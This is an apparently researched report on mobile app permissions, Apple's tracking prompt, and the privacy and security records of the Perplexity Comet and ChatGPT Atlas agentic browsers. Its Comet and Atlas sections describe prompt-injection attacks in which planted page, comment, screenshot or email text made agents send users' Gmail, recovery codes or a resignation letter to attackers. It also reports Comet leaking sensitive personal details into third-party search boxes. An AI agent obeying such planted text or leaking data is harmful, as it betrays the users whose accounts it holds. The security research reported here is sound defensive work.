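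In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app. The observations gave nearly the same result. Of the 24 people included, four looked at the permissions, ten knew about them but didn't look, and ten didn't know the screen listed any.

The survey also included a quiz. Each person saw three permissions, chosen at random, and selected what each one allowed an app to do. Only 8 of the 302 people who answered all three questions, or about 3%, got them all right. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct choice and no wrong ones, but 53% of answers included at least one correct choice. The permissions were hard for even experts to understand. The researchers learned only after writing the quiz that any app could view and edit the phone's photos without permission.

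People often overestimated what a permission allowed, probably because they read the large heading but not the small print. Android listed the permission to make phone calls under "Services that cost you money", and almost as many people thought it let an app charge their credit card as understood that it let the app place calls. People who believe every app can do terrible things have little reason to study the next app's permissions.

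Approval fatigue is the habit of accepting requests without reading them after seeing too many. Three of the ten people who knew about permissions but ignored them said they used to look at them. Another participant had stopped worrying about location because so many apps requested it. Around 90% of apps showed some warning, so users learned almost nothing from seeing one. Three or four people are weak evidence, and the study did not follow anyone over time, but it cites several earlier studies in which people clicked through security warnings that interrupted a task. Google had put all the permissions on one screen at installation to avoid training people to say "OK" to everything, but most people dismissed that screen too.

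Some results were encouraging. Five of the 25 people both paid attention to permissions and understood them fairly well, and 22 read other users' reviews before installing an app. Felt and colleagues suggested that a few careful users could protect the rest by complaining in reviews. This would ease the lemons problem a little, but only for abuses that careful users can detect.

### Path and Brightest Flashlight

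Path was a social network for small groups of friends. Its iPhone app let users look for friends in their contacts, look on Facebook, or send invitations. According to the FTC, version 2.0 copied the phone's address book to Path's servers whichever option the user chose. The copied data included names, phone numbers, email addresses and dates of birth, and the privacy policy did not mention the collection. Path wanted contacts because a social network is more attractive to new users when it can show them friends who have already joined. That explains why it offered to search contacts, but not why it collected them from users who hadn't asked for a search. Some of the harm fell on the people listed in those address books.

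In its 2013 settlement with the FTC, Path agreed to set up a privacy program and have outsiders assess it every other year for 20 years. It also paid $800,000 for collecting data from about 3,000 children under 13 without their parents' consent, but nothing for taking users' address books, which it had already deleted. When that practice became public in February 2012, iPhones let any app read the user's contacts without asking. Apple added a permission request for contacts that September.

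Brightest Flashlight was a free Android app with tens of millions of downloads. In December 2013 the FTC alleged that it sent users' precise location and a device identifier to advertising networks and other companies. The privacy policy said the developer might use information from the app but did not mention sharing it with anyone else. When people first opened the app, they could accept or refuse a license agreement that covered data collection, but the app started sending data before they could choose. In May 2012, Pearce and colleagues had used the same app to illustrate ads on Android.

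Android's installation screen would have revealed that the flashlight app was requesting the phone's location, but not that advertisers would get it. The FTC's final order required the developer to delete the data it had collected. In future, the developer also had to explain when, how and why it was using location at the moment it did so, and get the user's express consent first. The announced terms did not include a fine.

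### Requests at the time of use

Android 6.0, released in October 2015, moved the most sensitive permission requests off the installation screen. An app now had to ask when it first needed the camera, contacts or location. Users could refuse one request and still use the app, or withdraw a permission later in the phone's settings. iPhones already worked much like this for location and contacts.

The new requests gave people some context. A map app has an obvious reason to ask for the phone's location when the user taps "directions", while a flashlight app has no obvious reason to ask for it. People could also refuse a request without giving up the app. To limit interruptions, Android asked once for each group of related permissions and didn't ask about the less sensitive ones at all, so any app could connect to the internet without a request. Ad libraries could still use whatever permissions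 the user had granted to the app that contained them.

The change took years to reach every app. Apps written for older versions of Android kept the all-or-nothing list, even on new phones, and Google's store did not require developers to update them until 2018. Google had a fair technical reason to wait, because an old app could crash if it didn't receive the data it expected. But the delay also let developers who preferred the old list keep it for almost three years.

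### App Tracking Transparency

Each iPhone has an advertising identifier, a code that apps from different companies can read to recognize the same phone. Suppose someone sees an ad for shoes in a social media app and buys the shoes in a shop's app. If both apps report the identifier, the advertising company can tell that the ad worked and can show that person more ads for shoes. Until 2021, apps could read the code unless the user found a setting to limit it.

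App Tracking Transparency, which Apple introduced in April 2021, made this practice opt-in. An app that wants the identifier must show Apple's prompt, where the user chooses "Ask App Not to Track" or "Allow". If the user refuses, Apple withholds the identifier. Apple also forbids the app to track the user by other means, but that rule is harder to enforce. Apps may not lock features for users who refuse.

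PPC Land's *Apple faces four month deadline to redesign ATT prompt in Germany* (2026) reports that between 11% and 15% of users opted in to tracking after the prompt launched. It also cites an industry average of 38% for early 2026 from Adjust, a mobile advertising measurement firm. The two figures may be based on different ways of counting users, so the increase could be smaller than it looks. Some developers had also learned to show their own screen first, explaining why users should agree. Even at 38%, most people refused tracking, which had previously been on by default. Because people had to pick an answer, this is stronger evidence of their preferences than a changed default alone would give, although Apple's wording of the question may have influenced them.

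Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, told investors in February 2022 that Apple's changes would reduce its revenue that year by about $10 billion, or around 8.5% of its 2021 revenue. Meta had campaigned against the prompt and had a strong incentive to blame Apple for a disappointing forecast, but the estimate gives some idea of how much a single default can be worth.

### Whether Apple gained from its own rule

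Apple generally takes no share of apps' advertising revenue, but it often takes a commission when users pay for an app or buy something inside it. At a 30% commission, an app that replaced $100 of advertising revenue with $100 of subscription revenue would bring Apple $30 instead of nothing. Apple also sells its own ads, which compete with those sold by the companies it restricted.

The Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, compared Apple's two prompts. Other companies' apps had to use one with a raised hand as a warning symbol and the word "tracking". Apple's prompt for its own ads used the phrase "personalized" advertising and left more room to explain the benefits. In the authority's preliminary view, the wording and layout steered people toward refusing other companies and agreeing to Apple. Tsai (2026), in *App Tracking Transparency Changes in Germany*, quotes the writer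 Nick Heer's observation that the button for refusing was at the top of the prompt for other companies and at the bottom of Apple's.

Apple replies that the cases differ. Its ads use data from its own services and do not combine it with data from other companies, which is what the tracking prompt covers. It says the rule protects privacy beyond what the law requires. *UK App Tracking Transparency Lawsuit* (Tsai, 2026) reports that Apple, responding to a £2 billion claim on behalf of app developers in Britain, said it was "bound by the exact same requirements as all developers". That may be literally true without answering the complaint, because a rule against combining data across companies does little to restrict a company that already has plenty of its own.

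A four-year study by Reinhold Kesler, described by PPC Land, offers some evidence against the idea that Apple pushed apps into charging their users. Using apps in Google's store as a comparison group, it found that Apple's rule raised the likelihood that an app charged an upfront price by just 0.071 percentage points, or about 7 apps in every 10,000. The figure excludes subscriptions and in-app purchases, so it doesn't settle the matter. Apple also had another commercial reason for the rule, which it acknowledges and which doesn't depend on harming other businesses. A reputation for privacy helps it sell phones.

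Google, which depends on advertising, made the opposite choice in 2021 and kept Android's equivalent identifier opt-out. Each company's default suited the way it makes money. Two cases can't prove a motive, but the companies had similar technology, so technical difficulty does not explain the difference.

France fined Apple €150 million over the rule in 2025, and Italy fined it €98.6 million. The German case ended in August 2026 without a fine or a finding that Apple had broken the law. Apple agreed to remove the hand and the word "tracking" and to make its two prompts more alike. These commitments bind it only in Germany, but Reuters' *Apple to change app data consent rules, German regulator says* reports that the changes will apply in almost all EU countries. Apple said the existing prompt was clear and that German data protection authorities agreed. According to PPC Land, those authorities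 welcomed the rule but did not think data protection law required it.

Privacy advocates disliked the outcome. Reuter (2026), in *Kartellamt verpflichtet Apple zu manipulativem Design*, a commentary on the German site netzpolitik.org, argues that it weakens a protection that had worked well. App developers will get up to 4,000 characters (around 650 words) to make their case for tracking, where Apple had allowed one or two sentences. Dachwitz (2026), in *Apple muss Tracking-Schutz anpassen*, expects longer and more complicated requests, and the Android studies suggest that few people will read them. But developers will also be able to merge Apple's prompt with the consent request that privacy law already requires, so some users will see one request instead of two. The authority says it wants users to have a free choice and has no interest in raising the number who agree.

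### What carries over to agents

Approval fatigue is likely to be worse with agents. Android users saw the permission list only when they installed an app, and most still ignored it. Someone who used all 20 daily tasks on Google's AI Pro plan and got two confirmation prompts per task would see 40 prompts a day. Felt and colleagues recommended dropping warnings about harmless permissions so that people would notice the rest. An agent that followed this advice would ask before making a purchase or sending an email, but not before opening a weather site. An "always allow" setting, like the one in Meta's agent Muse, also reduces interruptions, but users give up later chances to refuse.

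Apple's rule is encouraging in that it greatly reduced tracking, whatever Apple's reasons were. A platform owner can change a default for every app at once, which no single user or developer can do. But platform owners would have mixed motives on phones, as Google does in Chrome, because restricting other companies' agents could both protect users and favor the owner's own agent. The German authority accepts that a platform owner may set stricter privacy rules than the law requires, as long as it doesn't treat its own products better. An agent built into the operating system might never need to request access that a rival has to ask for, so it would be hard to compare how the two are treated.

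The comparison with phones has limits, because an app permission covers a specific kind of data or function, such as contacts or the camera. People misunderstood these permissions, but each had a fixed meaning that a researcher could look up or test. Permission to act in a browser has no such boundary. It can cover booking a hotel, canceling a bank card or resigning from a job, depending on which sites the user is signed in to and what the agent decides to do there. Stowaway could work out the maximum set of permissions an app might need by analyzing its code, but nobody can do the same for an agent, because its tasks aren't set until the user asks for them.

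An agent's confirmation prompt can describe a particular act, such as sending a certain message to a certain person, which is much easier to judge than an Android permission like "read phone state and identity". But Android enforces its permissions with ordinary code outside the app, so an app without access to contacts cannot gain it by misreading its instructions. If an agent's model determines when to ask for confirmation, as it may in Chrome, text planted by an attacker can mislead the model about the task and also keep the prompt from appearing.

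## Perplexity Comet: a browser planned as a source of advertising data

Perplexity, a San Francisco company founded in 2022, runs an AI search engine that answers questions in its own words. Its agentic browser, Comet, shares an open-source base with Chrome. An assistant in the side panel can read pages, search the user's browsing history and operate websites. Months before Comet came out, the company's chief executive said publicly that he wanted the browser's data to build user profiles and perhaps for advertising. Companies seldom state such a motive this openly, so Comet is a good case for testing how much it explains a product's security and data practices.

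### What Srinivas said

Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, said on the TBPN podcast in April 2025 that one reason for the browser was "we want to get data even outside the app to better understand you", according to Engadget's *Perplexity is building a browser in part to collect customer data*. PPC Land reports that he said many of the questions people ask an AI are about work and reveal little about them personally. What they buy, which hotels and restaurants they go to and what they browse "tells us so much more about you", he said. Perplexity planned to build better user profiles from this data and could "maybe" show ads in its Discover feed.

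Srinivas objected to the coverage on April 24. According to The Tech Outlook's *Perplexity CEO, Aravind Srinivas clarifies on reports*, he called a TechCrunch article clickbait and said the hosts had asked him a hypothetical question about how ads might work in AI products. He argued that a good assistant needs memory and personalization with or without ads, and he promised that users could decline. Beebom's *Perplexity’s Upcoming Browser Plans to Track Your Entire Digital Life* adds that he described three options: no memory, memory without ads, and memory with ads. He ruled out the last for the foreseeable future.

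His reply is fair about the ads, which he had only said Perplexity might show. It doesn't explain his remark about why Perplexity "wanted to build a browser", because the company was already building one. But he had called data one of "the other reasons", so it may not have been the main reason. In an undated interview with Forward Future, he gave a different commercial reason, which was that most searches start in a browser's search box. Comet came with Perplexity's search engine as the default, according to MediaPost's *Perplexity's AI Browser Will Have All The Data*. In the Forward Future interview, he also said he had no plans for ads, since Google would keep winning if everybody had to sell them.

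### From paying subscribers to everyone

Comet was already late when Srinivas spoke to the podcast. He said Perplexity had underestimated the project and tried to do too many things at once, and that he was aiming for mid-May. The company released Comet on July 9, 2025, to subscribers of its most expensive plan, which then cost $200 a month. *AI startups believe Google's Chrome is vulnerable* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) described Perplexity as leading a group of startups moving into Google's markets. On October 2, Perplexity made Comet free for everyone.

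Releasing a new product to a small group first limits the damage if it has flaws. It also gives people a reason to buy a $200 plan, so the staged release may have been meant to reduce risk, sell subscriptions, or both.

### How Perplexity earns money

Perplexity had started selling ads on its search engine in November 2024, with Whole Foods and Indeed among the first partners. It said at the time that subscriptions alone did not bring in enough to share revenue with publishers, according to TechRound. By May 2025, it was handling about 230 million queries a month and expected to charge advertisers more than $50 per thousand views, according to Adweek figures that PPC Land cites. If every query had carried one ad at $50 per thousand, Perplexity would have earned $11.5 million a month, or $138 million a year. Actual sales were presumably far lower. Perplexity had far fewer queries than Google,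 so it had to charge high prices, and advertisers pay more when they know more about the person seeing the ad. That helps explain why browser data appealed to Srinivas.

Perplexity stopped accepting new advertisers in October 2025, according to eMarketer, the same month it made Comet free. It began removing ads late that year, and in February 2026 its executives told the Financial Times that they had no plans to pursue advertising further. heise's *Fear of losing trust* quotes one executive saying that with ads "a user starts to doubt everything". The Decoder's *Perplexity pulls advertising from its search engine* reports that the company was betting on subscriptions of $20 to $200 a month instead.

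Most of Perplexity's revenue already came from subscriptions. Tom's Guide's *Perplexity just removed ads to protect trust* puts annual recurring revenue at about $200 million by late 2025. On November 17, 2026, Eastmoney's *Perplexity首席执行官表示 年化收入刚刚突破10亿美元* reported that, according to the chief executive, annualized revenue had just passed $1 billion. Perplexity also charges for use. In September 2026, it began requiring "Computer credits" for Comet to control the browser, which angered subscribers already paying for Pro, according to Cubbins's *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason* (2026).

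Perplexity gave up on ads within a year of the podcast, and nobody has shown that it ever used Comet's data to target them. The company still has an incentive to collect data. In a little over a year, it went from calling advertising a financial necessity to calling it a threat to trust. It could change its mind again, which would make any browsing data it had kept more valuable.

### What Perplexity collects, and the defaults

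Perplexity's terms at launch in July 2025 allowed it to use "some data" to train AI models unless the user opted out in the account settings, according to Cloudwards' *The Race for Agentic AI Browsing*. Proton, which sells a rival assistant, says in an undated review that training is on by default for individual plans. Turning it off affects only data collected afterward. Perplexity does not train on business customers' data, and OpenAI makes the same distinction between individual and business customers. Terms.Law, an automated review of the privacy notice as of July 8, 2026, found that the section on users' choices did not describe an opt-out from training, though the switch may still exist in the settings.

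The July 2026 notice also covered targeted advertising on Perplexity's website, which visitors can refuse in a cookie pop-up. This could mean ads that promote Perplexity on other sites, so it does not contradict the company's decision to stop selling ads in its search results.

Perplexity says Comet keeps as much data as possible on the user's device, including passwords and card numbers. Cape (2026), a company blog post, says the browser may record data including addresses visited, page content, searches, downloads and cookies. It says Comet stores this data on the device and does not record browsing in Incognito mode. But the assistant needs some of this data to work. BGR's *AI Web Browsers Are Spying On You* notes that Comet uses addresses, page text and cookies for key functions and asks for access to the user's Google account, including email, contacts and calendar.

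On November 3, 2025, Perplexity added a panel called Privacy Snapshot. According to *Perplexity launches Privacy Snapshot for Comet AI browser*, users could now block the assistant on chosen sites or turn it off entirely. Comet also blocks ads and trackers by default. The blocking benefits users, but Perplexity gives up little by offering it, because it restricts other companies' tracking and not Perplexity's own data collection. Apple's tracking prompt gave Apple a similar advantage.

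The UC Davis study described Perplexity's browser assistant as the most private of the nine it examined. That assistant was an add-on for other browsers, however, and Comet works differently.

### The history setting

Shivan Kaul Sahib leads security at Brave, which makes a competing browser. In *Perplexity Comet leaks your entire browsing history to their servers*, Kaul Sahib describes turning off the assistant and every switch in Comet's privacy and security settings, then typing the address of a personal website into a new tab. A program that records network traffic showed Comet sending that address to Perplexity. Kaul Sahib first saw this in version 141 and got the same result in version 149 on June 27, 2026.

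On November 27, 2026, two Californians sued Perplexity over what appears to be the same behavior. Bot Mutiny's *Perplexity Comet Browser Class Action Over Browsing URLs* (2026) summarizes their complaint. Comet includes extensions that install and update automatically. The plaintiffs allege that one extension monitors the active tab and passes each new address to another, which sends it to Perplexity with identifiers for the device and the visitor. This allegedly happens on every page until the user starts a conversation with the assistant in that tab. Web addresses often contain search terms and sometimes passwords or account numbers, as Slashdot's *Perplexity Hit With Class Action Lawsuit Over Comet Browser's Privacy Lapse* (2026) points out. One plaintiff had used Comet to research child custody and medical conditions.

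The setting at issue is on by default and is labeled as allowing Comet to "access your browser history, navigate the web, and interact with sites". Both plaintiffs say they turned it off. According to *Perplexity Sued Over Comet Browser 'Sending Browsing History' After Users Opted Out* (Faisal, 2026), Perplexity promises below the switch that "Comet sends data to Perplexity only when necessary to complete your request". If the allegations are true, Perplexity is breaking that promise, because a user who never opens the assistant hasn't requested anything. Comet could send this data and still keep its history file on the device, so Perplexity's statement that it stores browsing history locally doesn't fully answer the allegations.

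Perplexity had not publicly responded by November 29, and no court has ruled on the claims. The complaint includes no test results, but it names the same Perplexity server endpoint that Kaul Sahib recorded. The plaintiffs' lawyers may have started from Kaul Sahib's blog post, so the two accounts may not be independent. Neither shows whether Perplexity stores the addresses or uses them for anything else.

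The complaint suggests that Comet sent the addresses for an ordinary purpose, to prepare suggested prompts such as "Summarize this article" for the side panel. Perplexity could have offered that feature without sending anything while the panel was closed or the switch was off. A fix would have been easy compared with solving prompt injection, and Comet was still sending the addresses months after a critic published the problem, so technical difficulty is a poor excuse. Perplexity may have been careless, or it may have wanted more people to use the assistant, which it charges for. Advertising is a less likely motive, since Perplexity was abandoning ads during the same months.

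### The audit before launch

Perplexity hired the security firm Trail of Bits to attack Comet before the browser's release. The firm did the work in April 2025, the month of Srinivas's podcast interview, and published its account, *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*, on February 20, 2026. Its testers built five attacks. In each, when a user asked Comet to summarize a hostile page, the agent took email from the user's Gmail account and sent it to the attacker.

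The planted text was disguised as a security check, a system warning, a message from the user, or instructions for writing the summary. One fake warning worked only with spelling mistakes that the testers had made by accident. When they corrected the spelling, the agent identified the warning as fraudulent and ignored it. The agent is hard to test because its response can depend on details as small as spelling.

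Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, says the audit helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". Perplexity acted responsibly in commissioning the audit, which was more than a formality. But customers could not consider the findings while they were unpublished. In February 2026, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents on the market, still listed Comet as having no documented outside testing. It also noted that Perplexity had published research on defending against prompt injection but no safety results for Comet.

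### Brave's disclosures and the October reports

Brave's researchers found their first Comet vulnerability on July 25, 2025, sixteen days after the browser's release, and published it in August. *Agentic Browser Security* (Willison, 2025) describes the attack. If a user asked only for a summary of a Reddit thread, a comment planted in the thread could make the agent look up the user's email address, start an account recovery and fetch the resulting code from Gmail.

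Perplexity said it had fixed the flaw and knew of no compromised data, according to Particle.news' *Brave Says Perplexity’s Comet Still Vulnerable to Prompt Injection After Patch*. Brave tested Comet again and found that the attack was still possible weeks after the supposed fix. Trail of Bits had demonstrated a similar attack in April, when a request for a summary gave an attacker access to Gmail. Perplexity had probably blocked the attacks it knew about without removing the underlying weakness. Nobody else had removed it either, and Willison doubts that anyone can build a safe agentic browser extension.

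More reports followed in October 2025, as Comet reached the general public. On October 6, ActiveFence, a security firm with no browser of its own, showed that hidden text could make Comet display phishing links. According to ActiveFence's *Perplexing* (2025), Perplexity later reclassified the flaw as more serious. LayerX published an attack it called CometJacking, in which one click on a link containing instructions to the agent could send an attacker data from services connected to Comet. LayerX said Perplexity had initially dismissed its report as having no security impact. That was a mistake, because connected services can include a person's email.

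Later that month, Brave showed that text too faint for a person to see could give Comet instructions when a user asked about a screenshot. Willison wrote in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* that he could not tell from Brave's post whether Perplexity had fixed this. Brave found another agentic browser, Fellou, even easier to attack. Sending it to a hostile page was enough to make it read the user's email.

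### Whether Brave's interest matters

Brave was developing a competing agent, Leo, so it stood to gain if people distrusted Comet. Kaul Sahib also has a smaller grievance, because Comet uses Brave's open-source ad blocker and Perplexity credited it only after discussions with its lawyers. Brave's interest probably influenced which products it examined and how it presented the results. Brave also proposed that Comet clearly separate the user's instructions from the web page's content, which made the problem sound easier to solve than it is. Willison warned Brave that its own product could be open to the same criticism.

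The interest has much less bearing on whether the attacks worked. Trail of Bits got similar results while working for Perplexity, ActiveFence had no browser to sell, and academics at the University of Washington later found conditions in Comet that would allow one site to steal another's data. In *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, Kaul Sahib also writes that the later disclosures showed a risk to the whole industry and that Comet wasn't a one-off case of bad practice, which doesn't help single out a rival.

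### From the advertising plan to the flaws

The plan to collect data for advertising explains why Perplexity might want a browser that reads widely and stores a lot, but not why Comet followed instructions planted by strangers. A company that hopes to profit from its users' data has good reason to protect it from thieves. An agent also needs wide access to do what its users ask, so Comet would probably have been able to read Gmail even if Srinivas had never thought about ads.

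Some of Comet's failures were more likely caused by poor quality control than by a desire for data. *SPILLage* (2026) gave three commercial agents ten shopping tasks, each with a lot of irrelevant personal detail. Comet repeatedly pasted long parts of the conversation, including details of the user's trauma, medication and employer, into other companies' search boxes. Perplexity earned nothing from this. ChatGPT Atlas and Brave's agent typed short product searches, which shows that the leaks were technically avoidable, although ten tasks is a small test.

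Pressure to beat larger rivals is a more likely explanation than advertising for Comet's weak security. Perplexity knew by April 2025 that a web page could take over its agent, released Comet in July, and opened it to everyone in October after Brave had reported that the first fix had failed. It could have reduced the danger without solving prompt injection. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* contrasts Comet, which ran on its own once a task had started, with OpenAI's agent, which stopped for approval before sensitive steps. Kaul Sahib praised ChatGPT Atlas for letting people use the agent without being signed in to their accounts. But approvals and signed-out browsing make an agent slower or less useful, and Perplexity may have left them out because it thought users would dislike them. The company had also let its planned release date slip by at least two months, which weakens the case that competition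 made it release Comet regardless of the risks.

The evidence would be stronger if an internal record showed Perplexity rejecting a safeguard because it would have reduced the data it collected or delayed the release, but no such record is public. If the lawsuit over the history setting survives long enough, it could force Perplexity to hand over documents about why Comet sends the addresses, but the suit does not concern prompt injection.

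## ChatGPT Atlas: default settings from launch to closure

OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas, an agentic browser built around its chatbot, on October 21, 2025, less than three weeks after Perplexity made Comet free for everyone. OpenAI closed Atlas on August 9, 2026. It had many of the same reasons as Perplexity to want users and their data, but it gave Atlas stricter default settings than Comet had and put more limits on the agent.

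Fortune (2025) described the aim as making ChatGPT the starting point for everything people do online. Investors saw a threat to Google, and shares in its parent company, Alphabet, fell 3.6% on the news before closing 2.2% down. Forrester's *Don't Call It A Browser War* pointed out that a browser would let OpenAI track what people do outside ChatGPT, and would help agents buy things because it could handle the sign-in. This resembles the reason Srinivas gave for building Comet, though here it came from an outside analyst rather than the company's chief executive.

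Anyone with a Mac and a ChatGPT account could use Atlas, including people on the free plan. Only Plus, Pro and Business subscribers got agent mode, in which ChatGPT clicked and typed in the user's browser. OpenAI promised versions for Windows and phones but seems never to have released them, since its page on Atlas's retirement has instructions only for removing the browser from a Mac.

### What was on and what was off

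The settings below come from OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) and the data controls page of OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* help section. The source for the chat default is The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026), which agrees with Privacy International's earlier finding.

| Setting | Default | What it controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Include web browsing | Off | Training on the pages a user browsed |
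| Improve the model for everyone | Same as the user's ChatGPT account: on for personal accounts, off for business ones | Training on chats, including pages attached to them |
| Browser memories | Off until the user opted in, during setup or later | Whether ChatGPT remembered details from browsing |
| Page visibility | Allowed, unless the user blocked a site | Whether ChatGPT could see a page |
| Agent mode | Inactive until the user started it or agreed to start it | Whether ChatGPT could act in the browser |
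| Help improve browsing & search | On | Sending OpenAI diagnostic logs, which could include publicly known web addresses |

OpenAI left the first setting off, though it had turned on the equivalent setting for chats. This is some evidence that it didn't build Atlas mainly to collect training data, since a company that wanted as much data as possible would have turned the setting on. But OpenAI also had self-interested reasons to be careful. People read bank statements and private messages in their browsers, and a model trained on those pages might repeat parts of them to strangers. Perplexity had also drawn bad publicity six months earlier for talking about browser data and ads.

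### How a page could reach training anyway

Suppose a user reads an insurer's page about fertility treatment, with "Include web browsing" off and chat training on. OpenAI does not train on the page if the user only reads it. If the user attaches the page in the ChatGPT sidebar and asks what the policy covers, it becomes part of a chat, so the chat setting applies and OpenAI can train on both the page and the question.

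When a user turned on browser memories, OpenAI's servers summarized the pages the user visited. Filters were supposed to keep out government ID numbers, bank details, addresses and private data such as medical records. OpenAI deleted each page's contents right after summarizing it. It kept the filtered summary for up to seven days and used it to update a lasting set of memories. One of OpenAI's examples was a memory that the user was planning a trip to Big Sur and had consulted certain websites. If ChatGPT used that memory in a chat the following week, the chat setting applied to the memory too.

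The memory route passed on much less than the attachment route, since a memory held facts about a person's browsing rather than the full page. But it may have been harder to notice, because the user didn't have to attach anything. Users with macOS 26 could have their own computer write the summaries, which kept the page contents off OpenAI's servers. Any user could block a site with the page visibility setting, which stopped ChatGPT from reading it or forming memories from it.

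Turning off "Improve the model for everyone" closed both routes, but a user who saw "Include web browsing" switched off could reasonably have thought that was enough. OpenAI disclosed the exception, including in its launch post, but there it referred to users who had "enabled" training for chats, although training was on by default for personal accounts. In September 2026, some ChatGPT users reported in forum posts that the training setting had turned back on after an app update or a change of plan, according to The AI Downside. OpenAI says it respects opt-outs.

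OpenAI may have thought of an attached page as part of the conversation, which is how the model handles it. The arrangement also suited the company, because the chat default covered pages paired with a real question and an answer, which are probably more useful for training a chatbot than the pages alone. Website owners may also have lost some control. They can block GPTBot, the crawler that collects pages for OpenAI, and OpenAI promised not to train on browsed pages from sites that blocked it. It did not repeat that promise for pages that users attached to chats.

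### Higher limits for making Atlas the default

OpenAI offered higher ChatGPT usage limits to people who made Atlas their default browser. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas Default Browser Promotion*, the higher limits lasted for up to seven days in a row, as long as Atlas stayed the default. Users on the free, Go, Plus and Pro plans could take the offer once. The higher limits applied only inside Atlas, not on ChatGPT's website.

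Search companies have long paid browser and phone makers to be the default search engine. OpenAI rewarded users directly, giving them higher usage limits for seven days if they made Atlas their default browser. After that, Atlas remained the default unless the user changed it back, and most people leave such settings alone. Links in email and other apps would keep opening in Atlas. OpenAI suggested a paid plan to anyone who wanted to keep the higher limits.

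The offer is direct evidence that OpenAI valued the default position enough to reward users for it. It did not require anyone to turn on browser memories or training, so OpenAI was seeking habitual use and attention, at least initially. More browsing in Atlas would still have led to more chats with pages attached and given OpenAI more information about people's interests, which matters more now that the company sells advertising in ChatGPT.

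The promotion doesn't seem to have won Atlas a lasting place in the browser market. Forrester had warned that Chrome would be hard to displace, even in Europe, where the law requires large platforms to let users choose a default browser. OpenAI also gave up part of its own default position four weeks after launch, when it let users make Google their default search engine in Atlas.

### The protections at launch

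The agent in Atlas could not run code in the browser, download files, install extensions, or access the computer's files or other apps. According to the release notes in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* help section, it also could not use saved passwords or autofill data, or read or write ChatGPT's memories. An attacker who took control of the agent therefore could not get the user's saved passwords directly from it. Parents could turn off agent mode and browser memories for their children.

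OpenAI had also trained the agent to ask before "many important actions", such as buying something or sending an email. This protection is weaker than the ban on downloads because it depends on the model's judgment.

Users could run the agent in logged-out mode, in which it had no access to their accounts unless they specifically approved it. On certain sensitive sites, such as banks, a feature called Watch Mode was supposed to pause the agent if the user looked away from the tab. The programmer Simon Willison tested this the day after launch on the code-hosting site GitHub and an online banking site. On both, the agent kept going after he switched to another application (Willison, 2025, *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*). One person's test of two sites doesn't show how often the feature failed, and OpenAI may have fixed it later. But recognizing a bank's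 website is much easier than stopping prompt injection, so the failure looks more like the result of a rushed launch than of a hard research problem.

### What OpenAI said about prompt injection

OpenAI warned in its launch post that hidden instructions could lead the agent to steal data from sites where the user was signed in, and that its safeguards would not stop every attack. The next day its security chief, Dane Stuckey, wrote that prompt injection "remains a frontier, unsolved security problem". He said OpenAI had tested the agent extensively, trained it to ignore malicious instructions, and built systems to detect attacks and block them quickly.

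Willison welcomed the admission and liked the rapid response systems, since OpenAI could watch for new attacks across all its users. He was less impressed by the filters. An attacker can keep trying until something gets past a filter that stops 99% of attacks, even though that rate would be excellent against random errors. Willison also objected that signed-in mode made users responsible for security decisions. Stuckey had advised them to use it only for narrow tasks on very trusted sites, which requires them to know which sites deserve that trust.

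Two months later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) said that prompt injection, much like scams aimed at people, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) reported that experts called such risks "a feature not a bug".

The December post also described an automated attacker, a language model that OpenAI had trained to find attacks on its own agent by rewarding it for those that worked. The attacker writes text to plant in a page or email. A simulator then predicts the agent's response and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses this record to revise the text, repeating the process several times before producing a final version. OpenAI hoped that its attacker would stay ahead of criminals because they can't see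 the agent's private reasoning.

In one test, the attacker put a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against such attacks and released it to all Atlas users. It published no figures on how often the attacks worked before or after the update, so outsiders could not tell how much safer Atlas had become.

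The post still advised people to use logged-out mode where they could, check confirmation prompts carefully and avoid broad requests. It repeated Stuckey's example of a broad request, which was to ask the agent to review the user's emails and take whatever action was needed. In February 2026, OpenAI updated the agent to be less "lazy" with tedious jobs, such as going through hundreds of emails to find things the user had to do. That request is narrower because it asks only for a list, but a signed-in agent still reads hundreds of messages, any of which a stranger could have written. While OpenAI was improving security, it was also making the agent better at a task that exposes it to attack, probably because subscribers wanted help with their email.

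### Whether OpenAI should have waited

The main argument for releasing Atlas is that OpenAI could learn things from real use that testing alone would not reveal, while Atlas's limits reduced the damage. Fortune (2025) reported that within two days of launch, one user had shown how hidden "copy to clipboard" commands on a web page could exploit Atlas. On October 28, OpenAI gave the agent its own clipboard, separate from the user's. OpenAI did not say that the report prompted the change, but the timing suggests it did. Keeping agent mode off the free plan exposed fewer people to its flaws, but it also gave people a reason to subscribe.

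If OpenAI is right that a complete solution is unlikely, waiting for one would have meant waiting indefinitely. Some people who wanted a browser agent would presumably have used Comet instead, which had fewer safeguards.

The best argument against the release comes from OpenAI's December post. OpenAI discovered the new class of attacks with its automated attacker, not through Atlas users, and neither human testers nor outside reports had identified the same strategies. It could have done at least some of that work before launch, and by the time it shipped the update, subscribers had been using the agent for up to two months. OpenAI could reply that the attacker would have kept finding new attacks however long it waited. That is a good reason not to delay until the search finds nothing, but it doesn't justify launching before the first round of the search was over.

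OpenAI could also have launched with only logged-out mode, which already existed, and added access to accounts later. This would have prevented the worst thefts, but it would have stopped the agent from reading email or ordering groceries through the user's account, which were among the main reasons to pay for it. OpenAI's choice is consistent with commercial pressure, but a company that cared only about pleasing its subscribers might well have made the same one.

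### The closure

OpenAI announced Atlas's closure on July 9, 2026, and gave users about 30 days to save their bookmarks and other data. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) called the closure more of a reshuffle than a retreat from browsing. The new ChatGPT desktop app had a built-in browser, agents could use a browser on OpenAI's servers, and people who preferred Chrome could add a ChatGPT extension.

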